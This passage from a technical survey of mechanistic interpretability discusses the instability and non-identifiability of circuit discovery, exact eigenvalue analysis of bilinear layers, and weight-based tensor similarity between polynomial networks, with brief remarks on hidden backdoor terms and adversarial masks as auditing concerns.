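Wu and colleagues reduced the variation between samples by using a more accurate approximation. EAP-IG gives every step between the corrupted and clean inputs the same weight, even if the activation changes mostly in one of them. In the example with max(0, a), suppose that a rises from −3 to 0 in the first tenth of the steps and from 0 to 1 in the rest. The average gradient is then 0.9, which EAP-IG multiplies by the total change of 4 to get 3.6, although the true effect is still 1. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in a during that step and adds the results, which gives 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1.

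They also proved that if an output is the sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by their true patching effects, while EAP-IG can get the order wrong. They tested both methods on GPT-2 and Pythia language models with up to 2.8 billion weights, drawing four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task. The circuits CEAP found from different sets overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, or more.

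The choice of prompt template was a larger source of variation. Researchers usually generate prompts from templates, which are sentence frames with slots for different words. For subject-verb agreement, one template puts "from the" between two nouns and another puts "said the". Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from many templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

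Adding more prompts does not remove this kind of variation. Suppose an edge has an effect of 0.42 in one template and 0 in another, and the threshold for including it is 0.20. If half the prompts come from each template, the average effect is 0.21 and the edge is included. If only 45% come from the first template, the average is 0.19 and the edge is excluded. Both averages are correct for their own input distribution, but neither matches the edge's effect on any actual prompt.

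Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in countless ways. In one case, they used a circuit from one prompt to design an intervention that would encourage plural verbs, but it encouraged singular verbs on another prompt. They also tested models trained to have mostly zero weights, which tend to have smaller circuits, and found that these models still used different circuits for different templates. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so it is unclear whether the templates had come to share an algorithm.

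### Different edges, same behaviour

Two circuits with low overlap contain different edges but may still compute the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The prompt contains five random words and a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model has to predict the sixth. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from fairly rare to very common, or from a mixture of the bands, which gave five conditions. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with three datasets per condition, producing 75 circuits.

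Circuits from the same frequency band had an average overlap of 0.795 in the smallest model and only 0.385 in the largest. But a circuit's average accuracy on other datasets from its band was between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy on its own dataset. Edges that ACDC selected for only one band helped almost as much on the other bands. In all but the smallest model, the edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

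Finding no difference is informative only if the tests can detect one when it exists. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Switching off components confirmed that six of these models used different parts for the two rules, and the tests detected this difference.

These results are compatible with template dependence, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the structure of the sequence. But they show that near-zero overlap between templates is not enough to establish that the computations differ. Wu and colleagues' reversed-verb case suggests that some differences between templates are real, and testing each template's circuit on the other templates would show how many.

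When circuits differ only because of extraction noise, Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. This raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their experiments.

Different analysis settings can also produce different circuits that perform about equally well. For the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues obtained a circuit of 28 edges with one setting and one of 10 edges with another. The circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard overlap of 0.086) but disagreed with the full model at similar rates, on 19% and 20% of prompts. *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes reporting the fraction of pruning settings under which each edge survives, which measures stability only across the settings tested.

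Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such alternatives deliberately. They found one circuit for IOI in GPT-2, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. With every edge outside the circuit set to zero, each circuit scored the right name above the wrong one on 100% of prompts. Chen and colleagues conclude that networks normally contain many mechanisms for the same task.

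The evidence that each circuit is sufficient for the task is strong, but it is less clear that the intact network uses both. Removing the first circuit and leaving everything else running reduced accuracy to 46%, no better than guessing between the two names, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges were still in place. The 96 shared edges may be essential, or the other active edges may interfere. A search over more than 30,000 edges may also find subnetworks that can do the task but contribute little to it in normal use.

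*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for alternative circuits among individual neurons and found that they were more common when the model was unsure of its answer than when it was confident. It also found that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

### Why the higher faithfulness score can be wrong

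An analyst with several circuits would naturally choose the most faithful one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* by comparing pairs of same-sized circuits found by the same method. Their main faithfulness score measures how close a circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's when edges outside the circuit carry values from different prompts. They then checked on new prompts how often each circuit gave the full model's answer or, for the Greater-Than task, a correct answer.

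Across four discovery methods, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The gap in these pairs was small, averaging one to two percentage points. Some of the reversals may be noise, since the test used 100 prompts per task. With that many prompts, the measured accuracy of a circuit that is right 95% of the time has a standard error of about two points, although using the same prompts for both circuits makes the comparison more precise. The two measures can also disagree without noise, because a tiny change in probability can flip an answer when two options are nearly tied.

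The choice of replacement values can make the problem much worse. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues made alternative Greater-Than circuits by swapping edges in and out of a published one. When they set the excluded edges to zero to compute faithfulness, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

They attribute this to the unusual values that the remaining components receive, so a circuit can score well by tolerating the replacements. To test this, they selected 100 persistent reversals and restored some of the original values outside the circuits, which corrected the ranking in 96 cases. Trying up to 50 restorations per case made success more likely, but they counted a restoration only if it also worked on prompts they had not used to find it.

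A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which edges are kept during testing. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that contributes at least one edge to the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that, for the edges common to all five conditions, this gave an accuracy 22 to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the common edges.

Faithfulness on a single prompt can also be misleading because it is a ratio whose denominator can be very small. Wu and colleagues define it as the change in M between the corrupted and clean prompts in the circuit, divided by the same change in the full model. If the full model's change is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the ratio is 21, whereas a perfect match would give 1, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that most of the extreme scores on individual prompts come from such small denominators.

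### What exact calculation could remove

Two analysts can therefore arrive at different circuits for three reasons, which call for different responses.

| Reason | How to detect it | Effect of unlimited prompts | Effect of exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-sample noise | Overlap rises as the dataset grows | Removes it | Removes it |
| Real variation between inputs | Circuits differ consistently between templates and fail when swapped | Remains | Remains, but can be calculated for each template |
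| Non-identifiability: several explanations pass the same tests | A search that penalises shared edges finds another circuit that works | Remains | Remains |

Exact calculation here means computing each edge's average effect over a stated input distribution, without sampling prompts. In the table of six edges, it would give the true averages, so it would always select the circuit A, B, C and D. It would also remove the errors of EAP and EAP-IG, though exact patching can do that too if the analyst has enough compute for the runs. The distribution of natural prompts has no known formula, so for a language model the calculation would have to use a narrower distribution, such as every way of filling one template.

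The threshold would still be a choice. Edges C and E matter almost equally, with effects of 0.21 and 0.19, but only C would be in the circuit. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) shows this problem without any search error, because it tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 influential attention heads. It used 2,048 prompt pairs and ran the test in GPT-2 small and in five models trained the same way from different random seeds. At the same threshold, some of the five models needed two heads and others three. In one language model, the circuit went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed.

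Even when the analyst can check everything, more than one circuit can explain a network, as with the XOR network and its 85 perfect circuits. Méloux and colleagues repeated that enumeration on networks of different sizes. As the two hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had only one valid explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

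Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Someone who wants to predict or change a model's behaviour can likewise use any circuit that lets them do so reliably on the relevant inputs. But an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden mechanism cannot rely on finding one sufficient circuit, because there may be a second.

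## Computing a bilinear layer's behaviour from its weights

For a bilinear layer, we can calculate every average exactly, because the layer's output is a quadratic polynomial whose coefficients follow from the weights. This removes the finite-sample noise in a circuit.

The layer multiplies its input x by two weight matrices, L and R, multiplies the results element by element (written ⊙), and mixes the products with a third matrix, D:

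y = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

Most current language models use gated linear units, which differ from bilinear layers by passing one of the two factors through a nonlinear activation function before multiplying. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, argued that a layer without that function is much easier to analyse. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that the weights of a layer with the function have no equivalent description as a tensor.

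Sharkey starts from an ordinary ReLU layer, written as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where m(x) is 1 for each unit that is on and 0 for each unit that is off. In general, the only way to find m(x) is to run the layer on x, so the formula does not explain the layer's behaviour. A bilinear layer replaces m(x) with Lx, a linear function of the input. Input features then affect the output only in pairs, and the effects of the pairs add up.

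A ReLU unit can compute some functions that a single bilinear layer can't. If three inputs are each 0 or 1, the unit max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) outputs 1 only when all three are 1, and no sum of single and pairwise terms reproduces that. This limit is part of the trade-off for a layer that is easy to analyse.

### The weight tensor and its symmetric part

Hidden unit h computes the product of two sums, (Σᵢ Lₕᵢxᵢ)(Σⱼ Rₕⱼxⱼ). If we multiply this out and add up the hidden units, output a becomes

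yₐ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Tₐᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ, where Tₐᵢⱼ = Σₕ Dₐₕ Lₕᵢ Rₕⱼ

T is the layer's weight tensor. It is third-order, meaning it has three indices, one for the output and two for the inputs. This step only rearranges the sum, so T describes the layer exactly. A layer with biases fits the same form if we append a constant 1 to the input.

A small example will serve for the rest of the calculation:

f(x) = 2·x₁x₂ + 5·x₃²

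Two hidden units are enough to compute 2x₁x₂ + 5x₃². One multiplies x₁ by x₂ and the other multiplies x₃ by itself, so L has rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), R has rows (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and D is (2, 5). With a single output, the tensor is a 3 × 3 matrix M with a 2 in row 1, column 2, a 5 in row 3, column 3, and zeros elsewhere.

If we swap L and R, the 2 moves to row 2, column 1, but the function stays the same because x₁x₂ = x₂x₁. M therefore contains some information about how the weights happen to be arranged that has no effect on the output. To remove it, split M into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

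M = ½(M + Mᵀ) + ½(M − Mᵀ)

The antisymmetric part, A, satisfies Aᵀ = −A. Its contribution to the output, xᵀAx, is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx. That transpose is also −xᵀAx, so the contribution must be zero, and only the symmetric part, B, affects the output. In the example, B has rows (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5), with the coefficient 2 split equally between the two positions for x₁ and x₂.

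Each quadratic function has exactly one symmetric matrix, because the function's values with one or two inputs set to 1 and the rest set to 0 determine every entry. Two single bilinear layers therefore compute the same function on every input if and only if their symmetric matrices match for every output.

### Eigenvectors for one output direction

A layer with ten outputs has ten such matrices. To study one quantity, we choose an output direction u, which assigns a coefficient to each output, and add up the matrices using those coefficients. In a digit classifier, a coefficient of 1 for the 9 score, −1 for the 4 score and 0 for the rest gives one symmetric matrix for the difference between the two scores.

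A symmetric matrix with d rows has d perpendicular directions of length 1, called eigenvectors, that it only stretches, shrinks or flips. The factor for each direction is its eigenvalue, so Bvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ. In terms of these directions, the output is

f(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ·x)²

Each term depends only on how far the input extends along one eigenvector. The term raises the output if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. Because that distance is squared, an input that matches the eigenvector has the same effect as one that matches its negative.

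The eigenvalues in the example are 1, −1 and 5. The eigenvector for 5 is the x₃ axis. The other two are (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2, which give

f(x) = ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁ − x₂)² + 5x₃²

and expanding the squares returns the original formula. A product of two inputs always appears in a spectrum (the list of eigenvalues) as a pair with equal size and opposite signs.

The eigenvalues also bound f between −r² and 5r² for any input of length r, whatever the input distribution. Since the terms don't mix, subtracting one from B removes that component and leaves the others unchanged. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* that training can make a similarly clean removal under idealised conditions, with small starting weights and a loss that compares the learned matrix directly with a target matrix.

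### An exact mean and variance

Now let the inputs be independent standard Gaussians. This distribution looks the same from every direction, so the projections vᵢ·x are independent standard Gaussians too. The square of a standard Gaussian has mean 1 and variance 2. Adding up the terms of f gives

mean = Σᵢ λᵢ = trace(B)

variance = 2·Σᵢ λᵢ² = 2·‖B‖²

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and ‖B‖² is the sum of all the squared entries, so neither formula requires finding the eigenvectors. For the example, the mean is 0 + 0 + 5 = 5 and the variance is 2 × (1 + 1 + 25) = 54. The variance formula requires the symmetrised matrix. The unsymmetrised M has the same trace, but its squared entries add up to 29, which would give an incorrect variance of 58.

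Estimating the same mean from N samples gives a standard error of √(54/N). Numerical analysts use the link between the mean and the trace in reverse. When a matrix A is too large to write down, they estimate its trace by averaging xᵀAx over random vectors x. *Hutch++* (2020), a paper on improving that technique, gives the variance of the average over N Gaussian vectors as (2/N)‖A‖², which agrees with the formula above.

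| Method | Mean | Variance | Operations for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| From B | 5 | 54 | 2 |
| 100 sampled inputs | standard error 0.73 | standard error about 19 | about 600 |
| 10,000 sampled inputs | standard error 0.07 | standard error about 1.9 | about 60,000 |

The counts for sampling are based on five operations per input to evaluate f and one to add the result to a running total. They exclude random number generation. Reducing the standard error of the mean to 0.001 would take 54 million inputs.

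The exact method also compares well with sampling for layers of realistic size. With d inputs and h hidden units, running the layer for one output direction takes about 4dh operations. The trace takes about 2dh, because it needs only the dot product of each hidden unit's row in L with its row in R, weighted by how much the unit contributes to the output. Computing the exact mean therefore takes about half as many operations as running the layer on a single input. A full spectrum takes many more. For d = h = 512, computing B and all its eigenvectors takes between one and two billion operations, about as many as running the layer 1,400 times. Sampling with that many runs would estimate the mean of one output to within about 3% of a standard deviation.

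The advantage disappears when the inputs are photographs. For any input distribution, the mean of f is the sum over i and j of Bᵢⱼ times the average of xᵢxⱼ, but for photographs those averages have to be estimated from a sample. Using the sample averages gives exactly the same number, with the same sampling error, as running the layer on those photographs and averaging the outputs. However, the stored averages can be reused for other output directions.

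For classifiers, the formulas give the mean and variance of a score but not the accuracy, because accuracy depends on which of several scores is highest, and that is not a quadratic function of the input.

### A term that the data never reveals

Suppose x₃ is zero in all the data we have, while x₁ and x₂ are still standard Gaussians. Every output is then 2x₁x₂, with mean 0 and variance 4. The average of ten thousand samples would be within a few hundredths of zero, which is correct for this distribution. But the samples would be the same whether the coefficient of x₃² were 5, 0 or −400, so we can't estimate it from them.

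The 5 is easy to see in B because it is both the largest entry and the largest eigenvalue. It matters because one input with x₃ = 10 would add 500 to an output whose standard deviation in the data was 2.

But we can't tell from B whether x₃ will ever be nonzero. The term is harmless if x₃ is a pixel that the camera always leaves black, but it may be a backdoor if an attacker can set x₃. We also can't tell from the weights whether the 5 was learned. When an input is zero on every training example, the training error doesn't depend on the weights that multiply it, so a large coefficient may be left over from the random starting values.

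The same example shows the risk of ranking components by eigenvalue. If we keep only the component with the largest eigenvalue, f becomes 5x₃². This is the best one-component approximation for Gaussian inputs, and it retains 50 of the 54 units of variance. On our actual data, it is always zero, so it captures none of the layer's behaviour.

### Eigenvectors of digit classifiers

Sharkey left open whether the simpler mathematics would help anyone understand a trained network. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) tested this on image classifiers and small language models.

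The main image model classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images. A linear embedding turns the 784 pixels into 512 numbers, which pass through a bilinear layer with 512 hidden units, and a final matrix then produces ten scores, one per digit. Taking each digit's score as the output direction gives a 512 × 512 matrix per digit. Because the embedding is linear, its weights can be used to turn each eigenvector of these matrices back into an image.

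For each digit, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. For the digit 5, the largest was 0.14 and the most negative was −0.18. The two leading positive eigenvectors match the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, in slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret but mostly seem to match features that suggest a different digit, such as an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 has its horizontal stroke. In a second classifier, trained on pictures of clothing, the leading eigenvectors respond to particular edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

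In an earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues measured how much of the spectrum matters in a similar classifier with 300 hidden units. Keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. They measured this on real digits, where discarding an important component would have lowered accuracy, which is reassuring given the trouble with x₃. The claim that ten eigenvectors are enough therefore depends on test data as well as on the weights.

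The eigenvectors were fairly stable across training runs. Over five runs, the leading eigenvectors for the same digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on model size. Paulo and Belrose found much less consistency in SAEs, with only 30% of features in common between seeds, but this comparison favours the eigenvectors because a shallow digit classifier has far less to learn than a language model.

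Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task whose answer they already knew. It came from another researcher's puzzle, in which a classifier answers "true" if an image resembles a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative, and "false" otherwise. People had solved the original puzzle using the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, because their method does not work on the original network, and decomposed the score for "true" minus the score for "false". The largest eigenvalue was 0.19, and its eigenvector looked like the target picture. The next largest eigenvalue in magnitude was −0.04.

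This task suits the decomposition about as well as any could, because a squared projection is large for both a pattern and its negative, which is almost exactly the rule the network had to learn. The network also needed a bias to set the threshold between the two answers, and the remaining small eigenvectors seemed to fit chance features of the training images. Still, the decomposition recovered the rule without using any inputs.

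### Overfitting and adversarial masks

Regularisation discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. In classifiers trained without it, the leading eigenvectors have large values at pixels near the edge of the image. Few digits reach those pixels, so they are a real example of an input like x₃. Adding random noise to the training images removed these large edge values and made the eigenvectors look more like digits.

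Test accuracy partly reflected the problem, since a moderate amount of noise raised it from 97.6% to 98.1%. But it was not a reliable guide, because rotating the training images without noise raised it to as much as 98.0% and left the patches near the edge in place. The two networks would have looked almost the same when compared on test digits.

Those patches matter only if an image has ink at its edge. Pearce and colleagues put ink there deliberately by building adversarial masks, patterns added to an image to make the network misread it. Adding an eigenvector for 3 would raise the network's score for 3, but it would also raise other digits' scores because eigenvectors for different digits overlap. They therefore took ten leading eigenvectors and used a matrix pseudoinverse to calculate, for each one, a pattern that has an overlap of 1 with it and 0 with the other nine. This requires no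 training and no runs of the network.

The masks worked even on a network trained with noise. They lowered accuracy much more than pixel-shuffled versions of the same masks, and the network misread more images as the intended digit. The mask for a 3 does not look like a 3. For a network trained without regularisation, the researchers could draw the mask by hand from the pattern in the eigenvector, using only edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images.

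This experiment also needed images, both to identify the pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of them and to measure how often a mask succeeds. The attack itself came from the weights. An attack is often harder to find by sampling than those statistics, and in this case random digits would almost never contain the right pattern of edge pixels.

The spectrum can also explain a single decision. One badly drawn 5 activated the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the classifier got it right because the negative eigenvectors lowered the scores for 6 and 8 much more than the score for 5. In a 2 misread as a 7, the straight top and steep slanted stroke matched the leading eigenvector for 7 better than those for 2. Each explanation breaks down the score exactly, but only for that image.

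### A negation circuit in a small language model

In the middle of a language model, there is no obvious output direction, because the 512 numbers that leave a middle layer have no individual meaning, unlike the ten digit scores. One option is to compute the directions along which the tensor varies most. On the digit classifier, the leading direction separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, mainly 5. For language, though, Pearce and colleagues relied on SAEs.

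Their model was a transformer with six layers and about 33 million weights, trained on simple children's stories, with bilinear layers in place of the usual MLP layers. They trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of these layers, using about 150 million tokens, and rewrote the weight tensor in terms of the SAE features. Each entry gives how strongly two input features jointly drive one output feature.

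They describe one circuit in detail, which they say they cherry-picked. It produces a feature they call "not-good", which is active on words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words like "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. The strongest entries connect input features for negation with input features that favour negative words such as "bad". Neither kind of feature interacts much with itself, so both have to be present for a strong effect. The layer therefore computes something close to an AND, where a negation in a context that favours negative words shifts the prediction towards positive ones.

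The spectrum has two outliers, 0.62 and −0.66. They are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, like the pair that the term 2x₁x₂ produced in the small example, as we would expect if the circuit multiplies negation by sentiment. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so their effects cancel. Adding a negation feature activates the positive eigenvector strongly.

These two eigenvectors only partly predict the feature's activation. The value calculated from them had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual activation, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains, 44% and 58%. Across many features in this model and two larger ones, with 162 million and 335 million weights, the average correlation on active inputs was about 0.65 with one eigenvector. With two, the correlation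 exceeded 0.75 for most features. Pearce and colleagues call the features "surprisingly low-rank". That seems fair for strong activations, but a correlation of 0.75 still leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained.

The interactions between features in such circuits come from the weights, but the features do not, so the paper's abstract is only partly right to describe the circuits as identified "directly from the weights alone". The SAEs came from sampled activations, the names "not-good" and "not-bad" from the features' strongest activations, and the correlations from running the model on text.

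The measured accuracy of the two-eigenvector approximation depended heavily on the SAE. Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same layer of the largest of the three models, each for twice as long as the one before, while the transformer's weights stayed fixed. The average correlation with the approximation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, but the SAEs' reconstruction error barely changed, from 0.17 to 0.15. A researcher who stopped after the shortest run might have concluded that two eigenvectors explain very little, and the usual quality measures would not have revealed that the SAE was at fault.

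### Why an exact spectrum still needs interpretation

The eigenvalues and eigenvectors are exact, but people have to interpret them. A researcher who says that an eigenvector detects the top stroke of a 5 is interpreting a picture, and the annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT study found patterns even in random directions. The adversarial masks are better evidence than the pictures because they show that the directions affect the network's answers, but a direction can affect those answers even if its label is wrong.

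Some eigenvectors are hard to label. In the earlier classifier, the three images that most strongly activated the leading eigenvector for 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image probably cancels the leading eigenvector's effect on 4s, so the leading eigenvector alone is a poor guide to what the network treats as a 1. Another eigenvector for 1 contained strokes with one slant in its positive part and strokes with a different slant in its negative part. Because the projection is squared, either slant raises the score, so a single direction represents two patterns.

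Another problem is that the decomposition requires perpendicular eigenvectors. The features a person would recognise need not be perpendicular, so the decomposition may split one feature between several eigenvectors or blend several features into one. When two eigenvalues are equal, the eigenvectors are also not unique. For x₁² + x₂², any two perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as the eigenvectors.

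Even without such ties, a term can have more than one exact explanation. In the small example, "multiply x₁ by x₂" and "take half the square of the sum and subtract half the square of the difference" both describe the same term exactly. The spectrum gives the second description, but most people would find the first clearer. The negation circuit is likewise easier to understand as an AND than as two opposing squares.

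Eigenvectors for different outputs need not match either. Suppose the layer has a second output, g(x) = x₁² − x₂². Its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues lie along the x₁ and x₂ axes, each at 45 degrees to the eigenvectors (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 of f. Two symmetric matrices share a full set of eigenvectors only if multiplying them in either order gives the same result, and there is no reason to expect this of the matrices for a 3 and an 8. Each digit therefore has its own set of axes. A researcher can explain any one score without cross terms, but the ten explanations do not combine into a single list of features that the layer uses.

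Stacking layers makes such lists much longer. The earlier paper applied the decomposition to a classifier with two bilinear layers by treating each eigenvector of the later layer as an output direction for the earlier one. Each added layer multiplies the number of eigenvectors by the width. With a width of 512, two layers give up to 262,144 eigenvectors per digit and three give up to about 134 million, so work on deep stacks avoids listing them all.

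## Comparing two deep polynomial networks without data

A deep polynomial network has far too many eigenvectors to list. But researchers often only want to know how similar two networks are, such as a model before and after further training, and they can calculate this from the weights without listing the eigenvectors.

### How the tensor grows with depth

One bilinear layer computes polynomials of degree 2. Each further layer multiplies pairs of the previous layer's outputs, which doubles the degree, so L layers give degree 2ᴸ. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) append a constant 1 to the input so that the network can also learn terms of lower degree, which matter more in most real problems.

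The full weight tensor has one input index for every factor in the polynomial, so its size grows exponentially with the degree. Dooms and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with three bilinear layers of width 256. If each layer consists of three 256 × 256 matrices, the network stores about 590,000 weights. Multiplying out the layers gives 256⁸ coefficients for each output, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Merging the coefficients that multiply the same inputs in a different order still leaves about 5 × 10¹⁴.

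### Inner products one layer at a time

To compute the inner product of two tensors, we multiply their matching entries and add the results. If the tensors are built from smaller pieces, we can compute it from those pieces without writing out all the entries. For example, the vectors p = (1, 2) and q = (3, 1) have the pairwise products 3, 1, 6 and 2, while p′ = (2, 0) and q′ = (1, 1) have 2, 2, 0 and 0. The inner product of these two lists is 3×2 + 1×2 = 8. We get the same result by multiplying p·p′ = 2 by q·q′ = 4.

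Dooms and colleagues apply this shortcut layer by layer. In the version that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use to compare networks A and B, each layer has a Gram matrix G. This is a table with a row for each of A's outputs at that layer and a column for each of B's, and each entry is the inner product of the corresponding two polynomials. Before the first layer, G is the identity matrix, because each input matches only itself. The table for the next layer follows from the current one:

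LL = L_A G L_Bᵀ, RR = R_A G R_Bᵀ, LR = L_A G R_Bᵀ, RL = R_A G L_Bᵀ

new G = D_A (LL ⊙ RR + LR ⊙ RL) D_Bᵀ

The term LR ⊙ RL accounts for symmetrisation. After the last layer, the sum of the diagonal entries is the inner product of the two networks, up to a constant that cancels later. The polynomials' degree doubles at every layer, but the table never has more than 256 rows and columns.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues don't state the total number of operations, but it can be calculated from the sizes of the matrices. If all of them have width h, an inner product takes about 16h³ operations per layer. A similarity score requires three inner products (A with B, and each network with itself), so it takes about 48h³ operations per layer. That is as many as running both networks on 4h inputs, or about 1,000 inputs at width 256.

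Dooms and colleagues also use Gram matrices to find the hidden directions that contribute most to a network's final output, and they remove the rest. Their algorithm needs more computation as a result. The appendix gives a running time of order L·h⁴ and memory of order h³, because the algorithm multiplies out each layer's own tensor.

| Task | Operations | At L = 3, h = 256 | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
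| Writing out the tensor for one output | at least h^(2ᴸ) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | h^(2ᴸ) |
| Comparing two networks | about 48Lh³ | 2.4 billion | order h² |
| Finding and removing unimportant directions | order Lh⁴ | order 10¹⁰ | order h³ |
| Running both networks on one input | about 12Lh² | 2.4 million | order h |

Dooms and colleagues expect memory to be the main obstacle for wide networks. At a width h of 4,096, storing h³ numbers at four bytes each takes about 275 gigabytes, whereas one Gram matrix for the comparison takes 67 megabytes.

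When they analysed each layer of their classifier separately, the effective number of dimensions between layers was between 83 and 229. Using the Gram matrices to track the effect on the final output reduced it to between 2 and 13. They could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. They also prove a limit on how much the removal can change the weight tensor, but leave a limit on the change in error rate to future work.

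All this requires a polynomial network, and the classifier was slightly less accurate than a ReLU network of the same depth (85.4% against 87.3%). *Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes a method called TensorLens that can also write an ordinary transformer as a single tensor. But that tensor's entries depend on the input, so the analyst has to run the model to find them.

### Tensor similarity and its guarantee

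Tensor similarity is the cosine of the angle between two weight tensors:

similarity(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / √(⟨A, A⟩ × ⟨B, B⟩)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is an inner product that does not depend on the order of the inputs. The score lies between −1 and 1, and is 1 only if one tensor is a positive multiple of the other. Every polynomial has exactly one symmetric tensor, so for a single layer a score of 1 means the two networks compute the same function on every input, up to a positive factor.

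The factor is harmless if only the highest score matters, but not if the scores are turned into probabilities. If two possible next words have scores that differ by 1, a language model gives the more likely word 73% of their combined probability. Doubling all the scores raises this to 88%, although the similarity between the two versions is exactly 1.

Scores below 1 need an input distribution to give them a meaning. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues choose the inner product so that it equals the average of A(x)·B(x) over independent standard Gaussian inputs. For a bilinear layer with one output, this average involves products of four inputs, xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ. Such a product averages zero unless the four factors pair off, which they can do in three ways. Two of these ways pair the factors of one network with those of the other, and the third pairs each network's factors among themselves. If f and g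 have symmetric matrices B_f and B_g, the result is

average of f·g = 2⟨B_f, B_g⟩ + trace(B_f) × trace(B_g)

Let f be the earlier example, 2x₁x₂ + 5x₃², and let g be 2x₁x₂ alone. The matrices share two entries of 1, so their inner product is 2. The trace of B_g is zero, so the average of f·g is 4. The average of g² is also 4, and the average of f² is 2 × 27 + 5² = 79. The similarity is therefore

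4/√(4 × 79) ≈ 0.225

On random Gaussian inputs, the cosine between the two functions' outputs approaches 0.225 as the sample grows. On data where x₃ is always zero, the cosine is exactly 1 for any sample size. Both values are correct for their own input distribution.

We can conclude little from the guarantee when the score is slightly below 1. If we replace the coefficient 5 with 0.1, the similarity rises to 0.996. But an input with x₃ = 10 still changes the output by 10, which is five times the standard deviation of g. A score of 0.996 therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor that an attacker can trigger with one large input.

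### Identical deep networks can score zero

For deep networks, the guarantee holds in only one direction. Suppose one network squares x₁ and x₂ in its first layer and multiplies the results in its second, while another multiplies x₁ by x₂ first and then squares the product. Both compute x₁²x₂². But x₁x₂ has no terms in common with x₁² or x₂², so the first Gram matrix and every later one contain only zeros, and the similarity is 0.

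Reordering all the inputs at once would fix this, but would require the full tensor. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore symmetrise each layer separately, and note that this allows a principled comparison only between networks that break their tensors down in the same way. A score of 1 still proves that two deep networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, but a lower score may mean only that they compute the same function in different ways. This is awkward because the measure is meant not to depend on how a mechanism is distributed across layers. It matters less for two checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) from the same training run, which are more likely to break their tensors down in the same way.

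The same shortcut also means that the paper's layer-by-layer recursion does not compute the average over Gaussian inputs. The formula for that average includes every way of pairing off the inputs, while the recursion includes only the pairings that match the two networks branch by branch. For one bilinear layer, the recursion includes two of the three pairings and leaves out the traces. Adding them is easy in this case and changes the example's score from 0.225 to 0.272. Without biases, the recursion includes 8 of the 105 pairings for two layers and 128 of about two million for three. Its score for deep networks is still a valid cosine.

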